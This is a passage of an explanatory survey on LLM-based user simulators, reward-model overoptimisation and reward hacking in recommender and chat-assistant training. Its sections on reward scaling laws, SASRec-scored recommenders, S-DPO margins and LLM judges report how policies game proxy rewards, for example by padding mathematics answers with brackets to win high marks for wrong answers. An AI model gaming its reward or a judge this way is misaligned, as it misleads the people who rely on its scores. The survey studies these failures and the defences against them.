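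- **ECE** is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and with human customers, calculated over five levels of task difficulty.
- **Eval** measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the conversation match people's answers.

Each of the first four scores averages several measures. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48.

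The table shows some of the simulators. The first row compares the groups of people with one another, so it shows the score to expect from a perfect simulator.

| Customer | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Eval | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
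| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 0.125 | 69.5 |
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 0.109 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

Of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index. Like most of the others, it fell short most in style. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a person might only ask for help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while many simulators politely suggested another way forward.

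These differences make the agent's work easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. An agent trained with these simulated customers would get little practice at asking for missing details or calming an angry person. The same could happen to a conversational recommender if every simulated viewer begins with a full list of likes and dislikes.

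Simulators were also too generous in the survey. GPT-5.1, the simulator Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on seeming human and 0.83 points higher on whether the customer would use it again, on scales with three to five options. But it rated the agent 0.15 points lower than people did on whether it had completed the task.

Taking the reward from a fixed rule removes this generosity, but the reward can still differ from the user's opinion, as noted earlier for SimRec and VerRec. τ-bench, for example, automatically compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement comes from known errors in τ-bench.

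The most surprising result is that CoSER, UserLM and HumanLM, which are fine-tuned to imitate people or characters, scored at the bottom of the table. HumanLike-7B, which is fine-tuned for the same purpose, scored 59.8. All four did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, so size doesn't explain their low scores. The agent also succeeded less often with these models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to more realistic behaviour. For example, UserLM sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

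In ConvApparel, by contrast, fine-tuning made a simulator more realistic. The results probably differ because of the training data. Google's simulator was trained on data from people doing the same shopping tasks, while the four specialised models were trained on other material, with no human conversations from τ-bench. Fine-tuning on data from the population being simulated helps, but a general-purpose "human-like" model may not transfer to a new setting.

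Rewriting the prompt wasn't an easy fix either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, so it doesn't rule out that a different prompt would work better.

The human participants in the comparison were role-playing and had no flight or refund at stake, so real customers might be less patient than they were. The software counted emotions and politeness mainly by matching words, a method that can misclassify sentences.

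*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 chatbot conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. The tasks were planning trips, finding recipes, choosing presents and learning a skill. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing presents. The two groups were similar in whether they explored one topic in depth or covered many. However, people talked to models from several companies, while simulated users talked only to GPT models.

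### How an activity setting changes taste

Many recommender simulators give each user separate traits for what they like and for how long they browse, which is called activity. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that when an LLM simulates the user, the activity trait also affects the user's preferences. They tested two film and music simulators, Agent4Rec and *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), by switching low-activity users to high activity and changing nothing else.

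The table gives Agent4Rec's results for films. Each user saw a list of 20 items, four to a page, with the best matches first. In one condition half the items suited the user, and in another one in ten did.

| Items that suit the user | Activity | Pages viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| Half | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| One in ten | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| One in ten | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

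Raising the simulated users' activity setting more than doubled their satisfaction, while making the recommendation list much worse barely lowered it. A very active user with a bad list was about twice as satisfied as an inactive user with a good one. The active users also chose films that matched their own descriptions less closely, apparently because the LLM had to find something to watch in order to keep browsing.

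Real users who rated more films on MovieLens gave lower ratings on average (Kendall's τ = −0.37). The correlation was also negative for music CDs on Amazon, but much weaker (−0.07). These figures compare different people, so they don't show that a person who starts watching more gives lower ratings, but they do suggest that high activity is no reason to expect high ratings.

Training with GRPO would remove part of this error, because a bonus that a user gives to every recommendation cancels out. The weak reaction to bad lists would remain. In the table, the active users viewed more pages of the worse list, so a recommender rewarded for page views would have learned to prefer that list. This did not happen for CDs, where the number of pages fell from 4.22 to 3.77.

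Kim and colleagues propose a correction based on each user's history. It calculates how often the user's favourite categories normally appear among the items they choose, then labels each page as above, near or below that standard. After two poor pages in a row, the simulated user must leave, whatever the activity setting. Simulated users then browsed fewer bad pages, but because the researchers wrote the rules, this doesn't establish when real people leave.

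They also added the simulated choices to a recommender's training data and tested the recommender on real choices. For films, correcting the Agent4Rec data raised the ranking score (NDCG) from 0.282 to 0.305 when the data came from low-activity users, but only from 0.2945 to 0.2950 when it came from high-activity users. Without the correction, data from high-activity users was slightly more useful than data from low-activity users. Satisfaction is clearly distorted, but the effect on a recommender trained with the data is less clear.

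### Resembling users and ranking systems correctly

A simulator can give useful feedback even if it sounds nothing like a real user. Suppose the film service has two simulated viewers. One types short, offhand messages like a real viewer but gives festival prize-winners a 9. The other writes long, polite reviews, but its ratings match the real viewer's. A test of human-likeness would favour the first. However, a recommender fully optimised on the first simulator chooses five prize-winners and gets a real return of 15, while one fully optimised on the second chooses the comedy break and gets 31.

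In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) studied conversational search, where a system retrieves passages of text in answer to a user's questions. They found that a simulator's ability to rank systems accurately was largely separate from its ability to resemble a real user. In their simulator, an LLM rated the passages that twelve search systems returned, and they ranked the systems by its ratings. They compared this ranking with one based on official relevance judgments from the US standards agency NIST. Agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) was 0.66 for one year's questions and 0.91 for each of two later years. Removing the description of the user did not weaken the agreement, so it came from the LLM's skill at judging relevance and not from any resemblance to a person.

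The same simulator was unconvincing as a user. Its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real ones. A classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best of several prompting methods lowered this only to 0.84, but fine-tuning on real messages lowered it to 0.45. Three people tried to pick out the simulated user in 30 pairs of conversations. They recognised the prompted version 28 to 30 times and the fine-tuned version 4 to 11 times.

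The added realism did not change how the systems ranked, but it changed the estimate of how well a system would serve its users. On 116 difficult questions, real users' queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those cases, the prompted simulator's queries still found a relevant passage 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's queries did so 14% of the time. Making the prompted simulator write short messages reduced the overestimate by only about a third, so the content of the queries mattered more than their length. On an easier set of questions, none of the simulators had a detectable bias. The "real" messages came from the organisers of the test, so they may differ from those of ordinary searchers.

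A company choosing between two finished search engines may only need a simulator that ranks them correctly. To decide whether the better one is good enough to release, the company also needs a realistic estimate of how often users will fail. Training a policy on the simulator requires correct rankings across all the policies that training might reach, a much larger set than twelve existing systems.

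The customer-service results also suggest that differences in style can be fairly harmless. GPT-4o's style score of 31.5 was among the least human in the table, but the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its success rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a more human style and a higher index, but a larger gap in success rates.

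Differences in what users accept are more worrying for a recommender. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, simulated users tend to accept most film suggestions regardless of the tastes in their description, while real users reject nearly half. Raising every film's chance of acceptance by the same amount would not change the order of the films, but if a simulated user accepts nearly everything, all films earn almost the same reward and the policy gets little information about what the user likes. GRPO would then magnify the small differences that remain, including any slight preference for prize-winners. A useful comparison with real users would therefore check which films the simulator accepts and rejects, as well as how many.

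### Checks against recorded choices and past A/B tests

Shopping sessions allow a demanding version of that check, because each step has a recorded human action. *AlignUSER* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce these actions. The model first learns to predict the page that follows each action, such as a product page after a click. Then, for each human choice, it proposes three alternatives and receives the result of each. It explains in writing why the person's choice was better, and is trained to produce both the explanation and the human action.

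On held-out sessions from OPeRA, a dataset of real online shopping, AlignUSER exactly predicted the shopper's next action 51.5% of the time. AlignUSER+, which adds memory and reasoning steps, reached 52.9%. To count as exact, a click had to be on the same product or button, and a search had to use the same words. GPT-4.1 scored 21.5%, and three earlier LLM simulators scored between 22.7% and 24.2%. Those systems were not trained on OPeRA's human actions, so the gap reflects the value of that data as much as the method. Without its comparison of alternatives, AlignUSER scored 37.3%.

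An accuracy of about half is better than it looks, because two real shoppers in the same position would often do different things too. Session averages were much closer. AlignUSER viewed 5.1 pages per session, compared with 5.3 for people, and its purchase rate was off by 2.5 percentage points. A simulator can get many individual choices wrong and still produce realistic averages, because its errors partly cancel. Those errors matter more when the simulator is used to train a policy, because the policy can learn to exploit the ones that raise its reward.

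The team also compared the simulator with 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. The tests' main measure was the average number of pages users visited. The researchers ran the simulator on every version of the recommender and used Spearman's correlation to measure how similarly the simulated and real results were ranked. AlignUSER+ had the highest correlation of the simulators they compared, by a statistically significant margin.

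Bougie and Watanabe had introduced the same 55 tests a year earlier. They also used SimUSER to choose settings for a live recommender. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) uses the tests again and describes a simulator called ContextSim, which gives each simulated user a daily schedule with a time, place, mood and budget. ContextSim uses only information from before the test began, so it can't learn from users' behaviour during the test. It also had a higher correlation than the older simulators. But all three studies come from one company and one private archive, and repeated work on the same tests makes it easier to build a simulator that suits those tests in particular.

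The correlation could also be high because the simulator captures differences between groups of users rather than between versions. Suppose each of the 55 tests compares two versions on a different group of users, and browsing varies more between groups than between versions. A simulator that correctly predicts which groups browse most but picks the wrong winner in every test would have a correlation of 0.9995 with the raw page counts. Correlating the *differences* between versions would reveal this failure. UserArena's check on a shopping service is more informative because it compares the simulated size of an effect with the real one.

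Page views are also an uncertain measure of success. People may visit more pages because they enjoy browsing or because they can't find anything to eat. Kim and colleagues also found that the number of pages a simulated user views can depend heavily on an activity setting.

In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built A/B Agent for films and fashion and added a more realistic screen. The simulated user sees film posters on a home page, can open a page with details, and can then watch and rate the film. Every action uses some energy, less when the page is interesting, and the user leaves when the energy runs out. The energy formula has no term for repetition, so simulated users tire of the site but not of a particular genre, such as thrillers.

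A/B Agent used five film recommenders, with three LLMs as the viewer. The table shows the simulated click rates beside recall, the share of the films a real person later rated that the recommender had placed in its top 20.

| Recommender | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall on real records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 9% | 29% | 0.007 |
| Most popular | 31% | 19% | 45% | 0.022 |
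| FM | 36% | 26% | 50% | 0.035 |
| AFN | 43% | 28% | 53% | 0.042 |
| DeepFM | 45% | 29% | 54% | 0.043 |

All three LLMs ranked the recommenders in the same order as recall did, although their click rates differed by up to a factor of three. Here again, a simulator ranks systems well without predicting how often people click. The records labelled "Real-World" in the paper are held-out film ratings, not results of live A/B tests, so they can't show whether people would have clicked on the other films in each list. The order is also fairly easy to get right, because the recommenders range from random choice to modern neural networks. The two closest, AFN and DeepFM, change places when ranked by NDCG instead of recall.

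Seeing the posters made A/B Agent's simulated clicks slightly more useful as training data. Adding these clicks to DeepFM's training data raised its AUC on real ratings from 0.7520 to 0.7541. Adding clicks from a version that couldn't see the posters lowered it to 0.7501 instead.

How well an evaluation method ranks recommenders can also depend on the designer's goal. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) compares an LLM judge with two methods that estimate performance from logs. The log-based methods ranked the recommenders well for accuracy, with Kendall's τ of 0.80 and 1.00, but poorly for diversity, with −0.40 and −0.20, because the logs mostly contained popular items. The LLM judge's results varied less, but it never ranked the recommenders well, with τ between 0 and 0.40 across three goals.

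### Policies missing from the archive

Past A/B tests compare recommenders that people designed and considered safe enough to try. A policy trained on a simulator learns to make whatever recommendations earn the highest simulated reward, and past tests don't include its results. The film service's simulator could perfectly reproduce the results of dozens of tests comparing a thrillers-only recommender with one that includes a comedy break, and still overrate prize-winning films, because neither recommender had suggested them.

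A larger archive helps only if it contains the kinds of recommendation that training will arrive at. Many tests of button colours, page layouts and small ranking changes would still not show how viewers react to an evening of prize-winners. ConvApparel is more useful here because it records people's reactions to a deliberately bad assistant, which a company would not normally release. But that assistant was bad in an obvious way, and simulated users also responded badly to it. The dangerous policy is one that gets good responses from simulated users but not from real ones, and a designer can't easily write such a policy in advance.

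Training also requires finer distinctions than most of these checks do, because each update compares policies that behave almost alike. Close comparisons are harder. When Zerhoudi and colleagues kept only the six most similar search systems, Kendall's τ fell from 0.66 to 0.33 for the first year but stayed high, at 0.87, for the second. A simulator that reliably separates a random recommender from DeepFM may do little better than guessing when it compares two versions of DeepFM.

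The service could repeat the comparison after training by showing the new policy's recommendations to a small group of viewers and checking whether the simulator's errors have grown since the test on the old system. In the example, a few real ratings of prize-winners would be enough to show that the simulator's rating of 9 should be a 3.

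## Experiments in which the true score is known

Checking a finished policy with real viewers shows whether training went wrong, but not when. To find out when, researchers need a trusted score that they can compute throughout training. They train the policy only on the proxy reward and record the trusted score at intervals. If the trusted score starts to fall while the proxy reward is still rising, the policy is over-optimising the proxy.

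Most experiments of this kind are on chat assistants or mathematics. A few are on recommenders, but the proxies in these are models fitted to purchase records or to text, not LLMs that play a user.

### A reward model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied language models that answer written instructions. Developers usually train such a model by having people compare pairs of answers, fitting a reward model to those choices, and training the policy on the reward model's score. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model took their place:

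1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences and served as proxies.
3. The policy trained on a proxy's score.
4. The gold model scored the policy's answers during training, but the policy never received these scores.

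The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

- **R** is the gain in gold score over the original policy, in standard deviations.
- **d** is the distance that the policy has moved, measured as the square root of its KL divergence from the original. The divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's answers, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and the original policy give to an answer. Picking the best of 16 answers every time produces a divergence of about 1.8, and picking the best of 1,000 about 5.9.
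- **α** is the gain per unit of distance when d is 1.
- **β** is the amount by which this gain per unit shrinks each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7.

The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the policy gains 1.8 standard deviations by d = 4.5 and has lost the whole gain by d = 12.2. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to d = 6.4 and raises the maximum gain to 2.2 standard deviations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula because it fitted their data, not because a theory predicted it, and it fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

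They link α to regressional Goodhart. If errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, regressional Goodhart can't make the gold score fall, so the decline must come from other kinds of error.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so a larger proxy helped by reducing β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it halted the policy sooner on the same curve but didn't raise the gold score at any distance. The researchers warned that the KL penalty result could depend on their settings.

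The gold model and the proxies were the same type of language model, and the proxies learned from the gold model's choices. The curves therefore show how a small model's errors grow when measured against a large one, but the gap between an LLM and real viewers could follow a different pattern.

### More data and other training methods

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the trusted score and found that the 2022 formula fitted such methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only exploitable flaw.

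The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

They derive this by treating optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of the 100 films in the earlier example averaged about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 would average only about 3.9. A larger KL budget lets the policy pick rarer answers, but it can pick well only among answers that the comparisons help to tell apart. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons provide no more information to guide further optimisation.

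Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. If the gain is strictly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data raises the gain by only about 40%. The exact formula remains uncertain because, for the smallest proxies, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%. A straight-line increase with M explained only 57%, so returns clearly diminish. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and tests with human preferences were left to future work. If the rule holds for simulators fitted to real users' choices, a service that collects ten times as much data can safely optimise only a little further.

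### Recommenders trained on another model's scores

*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source relative of OneRec, a recommender that runs on Kuaishou's video platform. A language model reads the list of items a person has bought and generates a code for the next one. The model's usual reward has the same two parts as VerRec's, a point for the right item and a ranking penalty for wrong ones.

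In one experiment, Kong and colleagues replaced the penalty with scores from SASRec, the sequence model that also appears in Zhang and colleagues' simulator. SASRec stayed frozen during training. The reward kept rising while accuracy on recorded purchases declined. Kong and colleagues suggest reward hacking as the cause but did not investigate how it happened.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, reports a similar comparison on Amazon's industrial products. The table shows NDCG, multiplied by 100, and how often the right product was in the top ten.

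| Training reward | NDCG@10 | Right product in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Right product, with ranking penalty | 12.6 | 17.1% |
| Right product only | 12.2 | 17.1% |
| SASRec's score | 4.1 | 8.9% |
| Similarity in meaning to the right product | 3.9 | 5.9% |
| *SASRec used directly as the recommender* | 8.1 | 10.9% |

The policy trained on SASRec's scores had only half of SASRec's NDCG. This is surprisingly low, because a policy that maximised the score for each person would always rank the product with the highest SASRec score first. SASRec's published results imply that this alone would give an NDCG of at least 5.4. The policy had evidently raised the average score without learning which products suit which person.

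The similarity reward did even worse, although it is based on a real purchase. It gives partial credit to any product whose text resembles that of the purchased one. A film service using such a reward might give credit for a dull thriller because its description resembles that of a good one. A reward based on real behaviour can therefore still be exploitable if it relies on a model to measure similarity.

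### Scores that every user shares

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, traced part of the problem to products that score well with everyone. They split SASRec's score for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the item's average score over many users' histories, and ε(u, i) is how much this user's score differs from that average. GRPO cancels out a bonus that a user gives to every item, but not a bonus that every user gives to one item. The policy can therefore raise its reward by recommending the same few items to everybody.

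They tested this on 15,750 users and 7,819 beauty products by training separately on each part of the score. The middle column shows how many products the policy ranked first for at least one user.

| Training reward | Different first choices | Right product in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 8.5% |
| SASRec's score | 837 | 8.4% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.2% |
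| SASRec's score minus the item average | 1,830 | 8.1% |
| Right product, with ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.8% |

When SASRec itself was used as the recommender, it ranked 3,407 different products first, so the narrowing came from training on its scores, not from its own rankings. Accuracy hardly changed, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety. Accuracy may not have collapsed for Li and colleagues because they used a learning rate about thirty times lower than Tan and colleagues did. On sports products, variety fell further, from 840 different first choices to 169, and accuracy dropped from 4.7% to 4.2%.

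Making the KL penalty ten times as strong barely helped, raising the number of first choices from 837 to 847. Subtracting each item's average helped far more, but on beauty products it left accuracy slightly below its level before reinforcement learning. In a version of the system that coded items differently, accuracy ended slightly above that level. Subtracting the average mainly restores variety, whereas the reward based on real purchases improved both variety and accuracy on beauty products.

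The same correction might help with an LLM simulator, though Li and colleagues did not try one. Suppose every simulated viewer gives festival prize-winners a 9, while thrillers get an 8 from thriller fans and a 5 on average. After each film's average is subtracted, a prize-winner scores 0 with every viewer and a thriller scores 3 with a fan, so the policy shows thrillers to their fans. The drawback is that a film everyone really loves also scores 0.

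### Preference pairs and SIRIUS

A recommender can also be its own faulty proxy. S-DPO, a version of DPO for recommendation, trains a language model to favour the item a person chose over a few sampled alternatives. Its implicit reward is a margin between the chosen item, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻. Apart from a constant factor, the margin is

log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

where π₀ is the model before preference training. Tan and colleagues tracked this margin during training and found that it could improve while recommendations got worse.

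For example, suppose training cuts the probability of the right film from 10% to 5% and that of a rejected film from 10% to 0.1%. Under the formula, the margin rises from 0 to 3.9, although the model is now half as likely to recommend the right film. The lost probability has gone to films outside the pair, which the comparison gives no information about.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the same kind of failure. Language-model recommenders kept improving on their training objective while the quality of their recommendations stalled or fell. The paper attributes this to training that concentrates too much on a small set of comparisons, an explanation that fits the example above. Its remedy, SIRIUS, adds learning signals that help the model separate relevant items from irrelevant ones. SIRIUS improved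 recommendations on several benchmarks and made the model less likely to optimise the wrong objective.

Preference training is still useful. On the industrial products, S-DPO reached an NDCG of 10.8, compared with 10.0 for BigRec, which learns only from the items people chose. But a developer who watches the margin may train for too long or pick the wrong version of the model.

### Language models as judges

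SASRec's scores come from purchase records, whereas a simulated viewer's rating comes from a language model that reads text. An LLM judge is more like the simulated viewer, because it also reads a description or an answer and returns a number. Researchers have studied such judges mostly in mathematics, where a program can check whether the judge was right.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A judge model with 1.5 billion parameters received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, then scored the response from 1 to 5. That score was the reward for correctness.

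When the policy was trained without any restraint, the judge's score rose steeply, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to fill its responses with extra brackets and formatting tags, which led the judge to give high scores to wrong answers. This happened even though the judge was given the correct answer, which a simulated viewer rating a new film doesn't have.

The table gives the accuracy of policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters after training. In the lower rows, an exact check of the answer replaces the judge.

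| Reward | Restraint | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| LLM judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge | KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM judge | Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact check | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Exact check | KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Exact check | Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty prevented the larger policy from losing nearly all its mathematical ability. For the smaller policy, the penalty's 3.5-point benefit is within the variation between runs. With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points, because it also limited useful changes.

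Gradient regularisation restrains the policy in a different way. It lets the policy move far from its starting point but penalises steep changes in the reward. Training maximises

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the policy would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often look like this: a few extra brackets turn a low mark into a high one without making the answer any better. A real improvement should survive small changes in wording or format.

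The method estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, shifting the parameters slightly in that direction and computing the gradient again. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

Ackermann and colleagues' results challenge the 2022 finding that restraints only stop the policy earlier on the same curve. In a summarising task with a gold reward model, they also tried resetting the reference policy of the KL penalty at intervals, which they regard as an indirect form of gradient regularisation. For one model, the resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62% to 78%, which no fixed strength of the KL penalty matched. The resets made no real difference for the strongest of the four models tested.

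Their theory assumes that true quality changes smoothly between similar outputs, and they warn that the method might favour an error that covers a broad area. Overrating prize-winners could be such an error. If the simulator gives a 9 to every film with a festival prize, replacing one prize-winner with another doesn't change the reward, so there is no sharp peak to avoid. Gradient regularisation looks more promising against wording tricks, such as a phrase in a conversational recommender's reply that happens to raise the simulator's rating.

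### Which flaw the policy finds first

Testers can list answers that an LLM judge wrongly accepts, but a policy may never produce them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the flaw that training will exploit first from two rates measured beforehand:

exposure = (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

In one experiment, a model was trained on mathematics problems against seven judges, with an exact checker hidden from the model. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. Predicting that pattern from the judge's error rate alone was correct in 6 of these runs, and predicting it from the model's habits alone was correct in 2.

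Suppose the old film policy shows prize-winners 1% of the time, and the simulator overrates 90% of them. The policy shows long documentaries 10% of the time, and the simulator overrates 30% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives exposures of 0.9% for prize-winners and 3% for documentaries, so the service should expect trouble with documentaries first. Exposure is less useful for predicting later problems. In several runs, a flaw that the judge accepted more often overtook the first one once training was under way.

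All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which GRPO's scaling helps to explain. In Lyu and colleagues' version, an exploit that earns the only reward in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.47. If five correct answers also earn the reward, the exploit's advantage falls to about 0.54. The equivalent in a recommender may be a user whom the policy rarely satisfies, because one overrated film can then stand out from seven poor suggestions.

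Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the policy by fine-tuning it on examples, because the original model produced them in only 19 of about 175,000 responses. The three runs without planted patterns had no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which available flaw training amplifies first, but not how often an ordinary policy discovers one.

### Recommenders without a warning curve

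Each of these experiments needed a trusted score to reveal the problem. Such a score is very easy to obtain in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, but no program can check whether a person was glad to have watched a film.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the training record can't fill this gap. They consider a reward that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. The complete record of outputs, rewards and gradients looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are not, so an alarm based on it goes off equally often in both cases. This formalises the example of the film service with two possible audiences. For the same reason, no restraint that uses only this record can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also losing correct ones.

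The proof rules out a guarantee, but a useful clue is still possible. In the school mathematics experiment, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge. A recommender team could watch for the same sign, but it would have to assume that its simulator's errors are sharp. Moya and colleagues show that checking whether some accepted responses are truly correct can support a correction that reduces wrong responses and increases correct ones. They confirmed this in small simulations and with a language model.

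The closest a recommender team can usually get to a true score is accuracy on recorded purchases or viewings, as in *MiniOneRec*. A curve of this accuracy would probably have revealed the problem with the prize-winners, because few real viewers chose them. But it can also give a false alarm. If the old policy showed only thrillers, switching to the comedy break lowers accuracy on the records, although real viewers prefer it. The curve can also miss a real problem, as it did with the beauty products, where variety fell by more than a third while accuracy stayed almost level.

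The more direct substitute is to collect real ratings at several points during training. Suppose individual ratings out of ten have a standard deviation of 2, and the service wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the 5% significance level. It needs about 16 ratings at each of two checkpoints to detect a fall of two points, but about 250 to detect a fall of half a point. Detecting a decline early, when stopping would preserve most of the gain, therefore takes many more viewers than confirming a collapse.

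## Policies trained on simulators and tested on people

Collecting real ratings throughout training is expensive. A cheaper check is to train several policies with different simulators and have people try only the finished versions. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same chat assistant with different simulated users, and 283 people then compared the results in live writing sessions. The assistant writes text rather than making recommendations, but none of the recommenders described so far went through a similar comparison.

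### One assistant and four simulated users

Every copy started as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Training repeated these steps:

1. The program takes a goal from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. An LLM had summarised what each person wanted.
2. A simulated user who knows the goal talks to the assistant, which doesn't, for up to five rounds.
3. Two LLM judges, which also know the goal, score the conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant helped. Their average is the reward.
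4. GRPO updates the assistant after comparing five conversations about the same goal.

One training run took roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The judges, the algorithm and the starting assistant stayed the same, and only the simulated user varied. The simulated user determined how the conversation unfolded but didn't issue the reward. Suh and colleagues built four versions from the same model with 14 billion parameters:

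- **Basic role-play.** A prompt tells the model to act as a user, keep its early requests vague and make occasional mistakes. Most earlier work uses this method, which needs no human data.
- **Role-play with real openings.** The first message comes from a real WildChat user, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** This version also uses real openings, and it adds a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of asking side questions.
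- **Fine-tuned.** The opening is again real, and the model has learned to imitate the users in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

When the simulated users had personas, all five conversations in a GRPO group used the same persona. Otherwise a conversation with an impatient user would have scored below the group average for a reason unrelated to the assistant's replies.

### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

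The researchers then tested each assistant with every simulated user, including those it hadn't trained with. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later WildChat conversations that mostly involved newer ChatGPT models. The columns show how each assistant was trained, the rows show which simulator played the user in the test, and the scores are the judges' averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

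| User in the test | Untrained | Basic role-play | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
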